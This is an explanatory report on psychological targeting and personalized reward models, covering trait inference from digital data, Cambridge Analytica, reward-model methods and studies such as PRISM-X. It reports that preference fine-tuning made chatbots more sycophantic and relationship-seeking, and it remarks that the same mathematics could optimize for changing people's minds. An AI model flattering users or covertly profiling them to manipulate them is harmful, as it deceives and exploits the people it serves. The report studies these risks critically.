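# Personalized Reward Models and Psychological Targeting

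## What are psychological targeting and reward models?

Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits, usually from data about them, and choosing persuasive messages to fit those traits. It comes from advertising and political campaigning. A reward model, a tool from AI chatbot development, scores a text by how much it predicts people will prefer it. Developers use these scores to train or steer language models, the programs that write chatbots' replies. In a personalized reward model, the score depends on who is reading.

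Psychological targeting and personalized reward models both use data about a person to pick words for that person. Targeting is meant to change what the person thinks or does, while a reward model predicts what the person will like.

### From a trait to a message

A targeted campaign starts by inferring a trait. Most of the research uses the Big Five, which *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely accepted framework in personality psychology. The five traits are openness (curiosity and a preference for the new over the familiar), conscientiousness (orderliness and dependability), extraversion (seeking company and excitement), agreeableness (cooperativeness and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset, with emotional stability at the other end). People vary by degree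 on each trait, and psychologists normally measure it with a questionnaire.

The next step is choosing a message. The Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* describes five advertisements that researchers wrote for the same phone, one per trait. The version for extraverts read "With XPhone, you'll always be where the excitement is." The version for neurotic readers read "Stay safe and secure with the XPhone." That second message is matched if the reader is a worrier and mismatched if the reader is unusually calm. A generic message, which might just give the price and the battery life, fits no particular trait.

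Last, the message has to reach the right people. When Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran the field experiments in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Facebook did not let advertisers select an audience by personality, so the researchers selected users by their Likes, the clicks that endorse a page. Users who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" tended to be introverts, and users who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. A classification in a journal of the Association for Psychological Science distinguishes finding an audience for existing content from writing content for a chosen audience.

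### How accurate is trait inference?

Psychological targeting depends on first inferring people's traits from data. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook Likes alone could be used to distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. A 2015 study by Wu Youyou and colleagues used Likes to predict Big Five personality traits. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, 2023), the study's model judged a person's traits better than friends or colleagues did when given a few dozen Likes, and better than the person's spouse when given 300.

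"Better" here means closer to the person's own questionnaire answers. Researchers usually measure this closeness with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means no linear relation between prediction and questionnaire, and 1 means the prediction tracks the questionnaire perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for. If r = .30 and scores are bell-shaped, using the prediction to sort people into the upper and lower halves of a trait places about 60 in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by chance.

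That is roughly what other research has found. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 42 earlier studies of computer predictions and found an average r of .30. Human judges did better, from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness, so the spouse result looks like a best case. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reported even lower accuracy for computers. It found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality (an r of about .22), and that a study's rigor affected its reported accuracy more than its model or type of data did.

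Language models may change this, because people now type long and personal things to them. The evidence so far is uneven:

- Simchon and colleagues trained an older language model on the comments of 1,105 Reddit users and reached an average r of .33.
- *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average r of .44 for a GPT-4 chatbot with instructions to draw out personality-relevant information during the conversation.
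- Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's spoken thoughts and video diaries, with no special training. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings typically do, or better.
- Zhu and colleagues had interview transcripts from 518 people. GPT-5 mini, working from a prompt alone, managed correlations between roughly zero and .16. GPT-4.1 mini, after training on other interviewees' transcripts and questionnaire scores, reached .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness in its better run.

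According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the Wright study covered a little over 160 people and did not directly test the models against friends or family, so the comparison with them relies on benchmarks from other research. Zhu and colleagues' .72 came from a test on about 100 people. Their interviewees came from groups as different as firefighters, college students and patients with multiple sclerosis, so a model could score well partly by recognizing the group. Still, an r of .72 would correctly place about three people in four in the upper or lower half on a trait, and the gap between prompting and training suggests that anyone with questionnaire scores to train on has a real advantage.

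The signal is weaker in ordinary chat logs, which are the most relevant test. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small classifier to sort each person into one of three levels for each trait. The classifier beat chance in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61% and notes that longer histories helped. A larger model would probably do better.

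Inference also extends beyond personality to health. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of .42 between people's own reports of psychiatric symptoms and language models' ratings based on a few minutes of audio. Researchers usually find similar agreement between a person and someone who knows them well.

### Cambridge Analytica

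Much of the public alarm about psychological targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that wanted to sell voter profiles to American campaigns. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes its method. In 2014 the company funded an app by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, that gave Facebook users a survey and collected their Likes. Kogan trained a model on the survey takers and could then score their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey. The app took data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million friends, and the company matched the personality scores to voter records. The app promised not to download identifiable information, yet it collected users' Facebook IDs. The Commission ruled this deceptive, on facts that the bankrupt company never contested. The case concerned how the company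 got its data and did not address whether its advertising worked. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the methods more closely. ICO (2020) concluded that the company had bought huge volumes of commercially available data, had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and had employees who worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. The regulator found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. The International Institute of Communications' summary, headlined *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), goes too far, since the regulator also criticized the company's poor data practices and said they would likely have brought further action had it kept trading.

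### Reward models in plain words

Cambridge Analytica needed a survey, a trait model and a separate advertising campaign to target people psychologically, but a chatbot company may develop a similar capability as a by-product of making its chatbot pleasant to use.

Basic training teaches a language model to continue almost any text, but not which of two fluent answers people would prefer. To collect those preferences, developers ask people to read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. They then use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model to score the chosen replies higher than the rejected ones. The reward model can also score replies that nobody has rated. Developers can use its scores to train the language model to write higher-scoring replies. Or they can leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-n selection, which means generating n candidate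 replies and sending the user the one that the reward model scores highest.

An ordinary reward model is trained on everyone's choices pooled together. If half the raters like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the pooled score serves neither half well. A personalized reward model fixes this by learning something about each person, often in the form of a user vector, a list of numbers that represents that person.

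This process resembles a targeted campaign. The user vector is inferred from a person's behavior, the score determines the wording, and the chatbot delivers it in a private conversation. Nobody has to name a trait or write an advertisement. The personal data available for such targeting is also growing. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health data. ChatGPT had written over 95% of its stored memory entries about these users without an explicit request, and it sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

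A personalized reward model, however, predicts approval, such as a rating, a choice between replies, or a thumbs-up. Persuasive effect is the change in belief or behavior that a message causes, measured against a control group. The two can differ. For example, a smoker may enjoy a sympathetic reply but keep smoking, then quit because of a blunt warning they hated. How much a good predictor of approval would help someone who wants to change people's behavior is therefore an empirical question.

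### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind is not wrong in itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, treats exploiting people's decision-making vulnerabilities as central to manipulation, and separates whether an influence is manipulative from how wrong it is. Combining the two accounts, we can define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

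The phone advertisement is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. If the phone is secure, "Stay safe and secure" is true, and the reader can check it. But the reader doesn't know that the advertiser chose that line because a model had flagged them as anxious. If deception is the only test, this is probably persuasion. If the anxiety is a weakness and the line works by stirring it up, it starts to look like manipulation.

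Simchon and colleagues call hidden tailoring to personality "arguably" manipulative, but concede that at first glance it differs little from ordinary audience selection. Motorcycle magazines, for example, carry few cosmetics advertisements. They think the difference is that the advertiser acts on traits that nobody can directly observe. Another worry in politics is that a campaign can show a message only to receptive people and keep it from the wider public.

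The purpose of the targeting also matters. Matz and colleagues point out that the same technique could steer people with early signs of depression towards professional help, or people with traits linked to problem gambling towards an online casino. Most people would object only to the casino, even though the inference is equally hidden in both cases.

### Reading the effect sizes

How powerful targeting sounds often depends on whether the writer reports the absolute or the relative increase. Suppose 10,000 people see a generic advertisement and 100 of them buy, while another 10,000 see a matched one and 130 buy. The purchase rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, which is an absolute increase of 0.3 percentage points, or three extra buyers per thousand people, and a relative increase of 30%. Both figures are correct, but the relative increase sounds much larger.

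Studies of clicks and purchases often report an odds ratio instead. The odds are buyers divided by non-buyers, so the odds ratio here is 130/9,870 divided by 100/9,900, or about 1.30. The odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the rates when events are rare, but not when they are common. A rise from 50% to 65% is also a 30% relative increase, but its odds ratio is 1.86. In the largest experiment by Matz and colleagues, an odds ratio of 1.54 meant about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with 10.

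Studies of opinion tend to measure attitudes in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by about 10 points compared with a control group. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, so a static message would move attitudes by about 7 points.

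To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results to d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individuals spread around the average). A d of 0.2, small by convention, means that the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 58% of those who did not. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

These numbers mean little without knowing what the matched message was compared with. A matching effect is the difference in outcome between a matched message and a stated alternative, which may be generic or mismatched. If a mismatched advertisement in the example had put people off and sold only 80 phones, the matched one would have sold over 60% more than it did, and still 30% more than the generic one.

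## How does a reward model learn one person's preferences?

A personalized reward model learns from people's choices between replies, as an ordinary one does. The model's output is a score for each reply, so developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. Most use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

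The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a number, its reward r. The probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(reply 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If reply 1's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

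Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Each recorded choice adds a penalty, −log σ(reward of the chosen reply − reward of the rejected one). If the model gave reply 1 a 77% chance of being chosen and the person picked it, the penalty is 0.26. If the person picked reply 2, the penalty is 1.46, and training changes the scores much more.

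The formula allows for people being inconsistent, but in its usual form it assumes that everyone shares one set of rewards. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that when this assumption fails, a pooled model's predicted probability for each reply in a pair is the share of raters who picked it. If 70 raters in 100 prefer the longer reply, the model predicts a 70% chance that any rater will prefer it, including the 30 who prefer the shorter one. A chatbot trained on those scores will write long replies for everyone. The model's error is always larger for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority grows.

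### Describing the person in the input

The most obvious fix is to keep the same formula but give the reward model some information about the reader, along with the question and the reply.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model one or a few samples of a person's own writing. The model writes out its reasoning about their style, then scores each candidate reply. For training, the researchers used other texts by the same author as good examples and texts by different authors as some of the bad ones. The score therefore measures how much a reply resembles the person's own writing. That is useful for ghostwriting an email, but many people who write curt messages would not want a doctor to reply to them that way.

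Giving a reward model more information about a user can make it less accurate. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave standard reward models a list of each user's past questions, and their accuracy fell. The models had learned to judge a reply against a question, and old questions about other matters interfered with that judgment. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn each user's history into a short list of points that the user would want covered. With that list, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no user information.

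### Weighting shared components

Most other designs represent the person with numbers. The model usually scores every reply on a few components that are the same for all users, and each person has their own weights for them.

Suppose there are two components, warmth and directness. Reply 1 is sympathetic and scores (2, 0). Reply 2 is blunt and scores (0, 2). Ana's weights are (1.0, 0.4), so her reward is 1.0 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0 for reply 1 and 0.8 for reply 2. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) gives a 77% chance that she prefers the sympathetic reply. Ben's weights are (0.3, 0.9), so his rewards are 0.6 and 1.8, the gap is −1.2, and the chance that he prefers the sympathetic reply is 23%. A shared model trained equally on Ana and Ben would put the chance at 50%, so it couldn't predict which reply either of them prefers.

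Each pair of weights is a user vector. The ratio of the weights describes the person's taste, and their overall size describes how predictable the person is. If we double Ana's weights to (2.0, 0.8), her taste stays the same, but the chance that she picks the sympathetic reply rises to 92%.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the components from data, so nobody has to choose warmth and directness in advance. It uses low-rank factorization, a technique long familiar from recommender systems. The rewards can be arranged in a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each possible reply. Each cell is for one person's reward for one reply, and almost every cell is empty. If people's tastes overlap, though, the table P is roughly the product W·R of two much smaller tables, where W holds each person's weights and R holds each reply's component scores.

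There are too many possible replies to list, so LoRe computes the component scores as needed. An existing reward model turns each question and reply into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns a linear map from those numbers to a handful of component scores. It learns the map and the training users' weights together. For a new user, LoRe keeps the map fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes a handful of choices. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so LoRe can represent someone who dislikes warmth only if one of the components rewards coldness.

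*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum in a system called PReF, which also chooses what to ask each person. After each answer, PReF looks for the pair of replies where the person's choice is hardest to predict from their answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per person, using more than about six components in the sum added little.

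To interpret the components, the researchers had GPT-4 read the replies that scored highest and lowest on each one and write a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These are matters of style, and none is a Big Five trait. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had built seven such preferences into them, so the method mostly recovered those preferences. Components learned from real people's choices might be harder to label.

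A small test of PReF on real people had 28 volunteers make 30 comparisons each. The system learned each person's weights from the first 15. In the last 15, the volunteers chose between a personalized reply and GPT-4o's default reply. They preferred the personalized reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That is a real gain over a model already tuned to general taste, but the sample is too small to say how large the gain is.

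### Putting the user vector inside the chatbot

Li and colleagues, who proved the majority result, leave out the separate reward model. Their method, P-DPO, is a personalized form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on people's choices. The reward is still there, but it is implicit in how training changes the model's behavior:

R(y, u) = β · log[ π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ]

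Here x is the user's question, y is a reply and u is the user. The model in training writes that reply for that user with probability π, and the original model writes it with probability π₀. A reply has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model in training closer to the original.

For a choice in which the user preferred y₁ to y₂, training minimizes:

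−[ α · log σ(R(y₁, u) − R(y₂, u)) + (1 − α) · log σ(R(y₁, u₀) − R(y₂, u₀)) ]

The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty, calculated with this person's user vector. The second term treats the same choice as if it came from a generic user, u₀, whose vector is shaped by all the training data. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. With α at 1, the generic vector would learn nothing, and the model would have no sensible default for new users. With α at 0, the method is effectively ordinary pooled training. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their simulated tests.

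In the version Li and colleagues found best for large groups, the user vector is e_i = V·w_i, where V is a bank of K shared components and w_i is the list of K weights for person i. This is the same kind of mixture as Ana's and Ben's, but it combines short runs of "soft tokens" instead of scores. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that the system places in front of the question as if they were words, and they change what the language model writes. A company that uses this method needs to store only K numbers per customer, and Li and colleagues tried K = 10 and K = 100.

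In one experiment, Li and colleagues took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. No summary in the training data was empty, but if shorter is always better, the best summary has no words. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since an empty summary is optimal under their formula. The result also shows that a model can predict someone's choices correctly and still, when optimized to maximize that prediction, produce something the person would never want.

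### Learning from a handful of choices

Few users will answer 40 questions before they start chatting, and a developer usually knows little about any one person. Two further designs address this lack of information.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a second network, an encoder, to estimate a hidden variable z, which represents a person's taste, from a few of that person's comparisons. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and the reward for a reply depends on both the reply and z. The training objective favors distributions that make the person's choices probable. It also penalizes distributions that stray far from a standard starting distribution, which discourages the encoder from memorizing individuals.

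The method needs only several choices that the developer knows came from the same person, without a profile or name. Because the encoder gives a distribution, the system can also measure its uncertainty and ask the questions that would reduce it most. However, it may not make good use of longer histories. In a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users, variational preference learning beat the original model's replies 78% of the time after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 85%.

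*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning, which means training a model so that it will be easy to train further. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, also gives each user a weighted mix of components, but it focuses on learning good starting weights. It splits each training user's choices into two sets. An inner loop starts from shared weights and adjusts them slightly to fit the first set. An outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the second set, then changes the shared starting weights and the components so that the same small adjustment would predict the second set better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in the outer loop.

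Suppose the starting weights for warmth and directness are both 0.65, so that a new user is predicted to be equally likely to prefer the sympathetic or the blunt reply. The user picks the blunt one. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for warmth falls to 0.55 and the weight for directness rises to 0.75, which raises the predicted chance that this user prefers the blunt reply to 60%. With good starting weights, such steps quickly lead to most people's tastes. Cai and colleagues needed only two components, and adding more made no clear difference.

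All these methods learn whatever the training labels record. A developer could use the same mathematics but replace the question "which reply did you prefer?" with a measure of which reply changed the person's mind.

### How accurate are the predictions?

PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, is the main source of real people's choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own questions, read replies from up to four language models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM records who gave each rating.

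Researchers usually hide some of each person's choices and count how often the reward model scores the preferred reply higher. Guessing would get 50%. Bose and colleagues ran this test on PRISM in 2025, and Cai and colleagues re-ran several of the same methods in 2026:

| Method | 2025 test | 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 61.4% | 64.3% |
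| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not yet published | 65.3% |

LoRe beat the shared model by 8.5 points in Bose and colleagues' tests but lost to it by 1.4 in Cai and colleagues' re-run. Both teams averaged over 20 random splits of the users, and results varied by only about a point between splits, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Neither team was neutral, since Bose and colleagues developed LoRe and Cai and colleagues were testing a rival to it. If the re-run is right, the best personalized model beats a model that uses no information about the user by less than one percentage point.

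Tests on simulated users have given conflicting results. PersonalLLM is a dataset of artificial users whose preferences are each a weighted mix of ten reward models, the structure that factorized methods assume. Bose and colleagues reported 93.8% for LoRe on the dataset's most diverse users and 86.4% for a shared model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports the opposite order, with LoRe at 89.0% and the shared model at 90.4%. PReF scored 94.4% on users from its training data but only 81.1% on new ones, which suggests that it had partly memorized the users it was trained on. The paper's own new method, which combines the variational and factorized approaches, scored highest at 95.3%. In each comparison the researchers' own method came first, which is a reason to discount the margins.

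Part of the problem is that PRISM has so little data per person, only about four training choices each in the 2025 test. But more data may not help much. The Reddit summary dataset has 40 annotators with thousands of choices each. When Cai and colleagues trained on 100 choices per person, Meta Reward Modeling reached 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for the shared model. Perhaps people don't differ much in what they want from a summary.

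The models also serve some people badly, which the averages don't show. For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest scores, a version of Meta Reward Modeling picked the preferred reply about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of these scores are low by chance, because the tests were short and the group was selected for its low scores. Still, the older methods did even worse on the same measure.

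Ma and colleagues built a benchmark for personal needs. They took 2,830 questions from different users, each with a checklist of points that a good answer for that user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the checklist and another that avoided it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best reward model, and it chose the checklist answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Models fine-tuned for personalization chose it in 49% to 68% of cases.

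These scores are hard to interpret. Each user contributed only one question, so the personalized models had no history of choices from which to learn a user vector. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user. A score of 76% therefore mostly reflects how much a personal checklist overlaps with general standards for a good answer. The checklist answers were also slightly better overall, with human annotators rating them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

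High accuracy may not lead to better replies either. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores and again by the quality of the replies they selected from 16 candidates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, and it rose to 0.37 when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot instead. Both figures were higher than for earlier personalized benchmarks, but with only six models, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

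In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five language models relevant facts about real users and had human annotators compare the personalized replies with generic ones. The annotators found 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them, but the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.325 and were judging replies meant for somebody else. The reward models were also not personalized, since they learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. The study is therefore better evidence that strangers are poor judges of what suits a person than that reward models can't learn one person's preferences.

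### Asking the people themselves

In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries to talk with models they had trained on the participants' earlier ratings. This is the best available test of whether a user vector captures something about a real person.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

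- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no extra training.
- The pooled model was the same one after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM choices.
- The personalized model used P-DPO, with a user vector of ten soft tokens for each participant.
- The prompted model had no extra training but received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or on a fuller summary by GPT-4o. Some participants got a larger, 70B version.

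The participants had four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw all four replies side by side and picked a favorite. They chatted with every model for at least two minutes, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

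| Model | Favorite first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 |

Training on human choices clearly helped, but knowing who had made each choice added very little. The pooled model, which did not use individuals' identities, achieved three quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings. The remaining gap of 1.46 points on a 100-point scale was statistically significant. The differences in first choices and price just missed significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the two did not differ significantly.

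One possible explanation, raised by Kirk and colleagues, is that the pooled model was already somewhat personal. People who ask about different things often want different kinds of answer, so a model can learn what suits a question without knowing who asked it. If participants returned with the same interests and writing style, their questions would have helped the model predict their preferences. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of an ideal AI still fit.

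Reply length also explains part of the results. First replies from the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favorite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The user vectors therefore seem to carry some information beyond a taste for longer answers. The prompted model did poorly largely because its replies were short, and its result is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which use much stronger models and better prompts.

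Participants also guessed which reply came from a model that had information about them, and in 79.4% of rounds they chose the reply they liked best. People seem to take liking a reply as evidence that it was written for them, so a user's feeling of being understood doesn't reliably indicate how much information a system has about them.

Participants' stated preferences also predicted their behavior weakly, even within a single conversation. The model they said they preferred was the one they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

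### What the fine-tuned models learned to do

To see what the participants were rewarding, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool. Replies also became 0.46 points more specific and slightly less opinionated.

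Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of the first three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity (concrete, tailored content) was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Training on participants' choices also increased sycophancy.

Training on people's choices caused this, with or without user vectors, so personalization is not to blame. The comparison was between both fine-tuned models and the two without fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues worry that a reply that pleases someone in a ten-minute trial may serve that person badly over months of use, but the study did not follow anyone long enough to see such harm.

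When a model was more sycophantic in one turn of a conversation, the participant tended to be more agreeable in the next. The participant's agreeableness had a stronger effect on the model's sycophancy than the reverse. Relationship-seeking followed the same pattern.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Much of the evidence for personalized models comes from language models acting as users. Li and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o judge P-DPO on PRISM in the role of each participant. Depending on the version, GPT-4o preferred the personalized model's reply to the pooled model's in 62% to 66% of cases, counting ties as wins, on just 76 samples from 20 people. The real participants in PRISM-X showed a much weaker preference. In rounds where either the personalized or the pooled model wrote their favorite first reply, the personalized model wrote it about 53% of the time.

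Kirk and colleagues tested such simulations. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, stated values and description of an ideal AI, and had it go through the same experiment. In aggregate, it did very well. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same order as the humans did.

GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It picked a participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time when shown that person's conversations, compared with 25% by chance. When it held its own conversations instead, it did so 32.3% of the time. Participants' ratings matched their own rankings 68.8% of the time, which is a fair estimate of the best any predictor could do.

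The simulated users also had habits that the real ones lacked. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position only 7.2%, while real people showed a slight preference for the last. They flattered the chatbot, wrote in polished paragraphs and kept repeating their demographic details. They tended to discuss safe policy questions such as universal basic income, whereas real people brought up abortion and Israel–Palestine. GPT-4o is an old model now, and researchers have since trained better simulators. But a simulation that ranks four products correctly may still capture very little about any one customer's preferences, which a personalized reward model is meant to learn.

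### Which kinds of personalization do people accept?

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six ways of personalizing a chatbot, and how much control each would leave them. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as ratings of its replies or stated preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer things about people without asking averaged 52.5. Chat history fell in the middle because participants found it useful but felt it took away some of their control. Psychological characteristics and physiological responses scored lowest.

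On this evidence, people are fairly happy for a chatbot to learn from their ratings and much less happy for it to use a psychological profile. The difference may be less clear in practice than in a survey. A user vector comes from ratings, the kind of data participants found most acceptable, but users can't see what its numbers represent.

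## What do laboratory studies of matched messages find?

In a typical experiment on matched messages, researchers first measure a trait or motive with a questionnaire. They then randomly assign each person to read a matched, mismatched or generic message. Afterwards they record each person's attitude to the product or cause, intention to buy or help, or, less often, actions. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups should come from the messages rather than the people.

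Some researchers skip the questionnaire and infer the motive from group membership, for example by assuming that Americans put the individual first and Koreans put the group first. Others create a motive with a task that puts participants in a cautious or ambitious frame of mind just before they read the message.

### An early example

The five phone advertisements described earlier come from *Personalized Persuasion* by Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012). The 324 participants rated the advertisements and filled in a personality questionnaire. Each advertisement got higher ratings from the people whose personality it fitted.

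The weak point is the outcome measure, which was self-reported ratings rather than purchases. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants rated statements such as "I find this advertisement to be persuasive" and "this is an effective advertisement", along with one about whether they would buy the phone after seeing the advertisement. To rate the first two, people had to judge how much the advertisement influenced them, which they may not know.

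### Do ratings identify the messages that work?

Campaign designers often choose between draft messages by asking people which one seems more persuasive. Defenders of this practice usually cite the correlation between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that such ratings are valuable for planning campaigns.

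But that correlation compares people, and a designer needs to compare messages. A smoker who already wants to quit will probably give any anti-smoking advertisement a high rating, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Suppose three smokers see advertisement A and three others see advertisement B. Each rates the advertisement from 0 to 10 and then rates their intention to quit on the same scale:

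| | Ratings of the advertisement | Intentions to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |
| Advertisement B | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) |

Across the six smokers, ratings and intentions to quit have a correlation of .83. But advertisement A has the higher average rating even though advertisement B leaves people more willing to quit, so a designer who relied on the ratings would pick the wrong one.

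Across 151 pairs of messages with both persuasiveness ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Persuasiveness ratings are closely related to approval, which reward models predict, so this is some of the most direct evidence that approval is a poor guide to persuasive effect. However, the finding concerns average ratings, and one person's ratings might predict that person's own behavior better.

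Measuring people's attitudes and intentions after they have read different messages is a much better way to compare the messages than asking people to judge them. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. If one message changes attitudes to exercise more than another does, it will probably also get more people to exercise, though the effect of either message on behavior may be small.

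### The largest meta-analysis

In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 5,251 results from 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. They did not count ratings of the message itself as attitudes, which avoids the main problem with the phone study. They also required random assignment and compared each matched message with another message meant to persuade people of the same thing.

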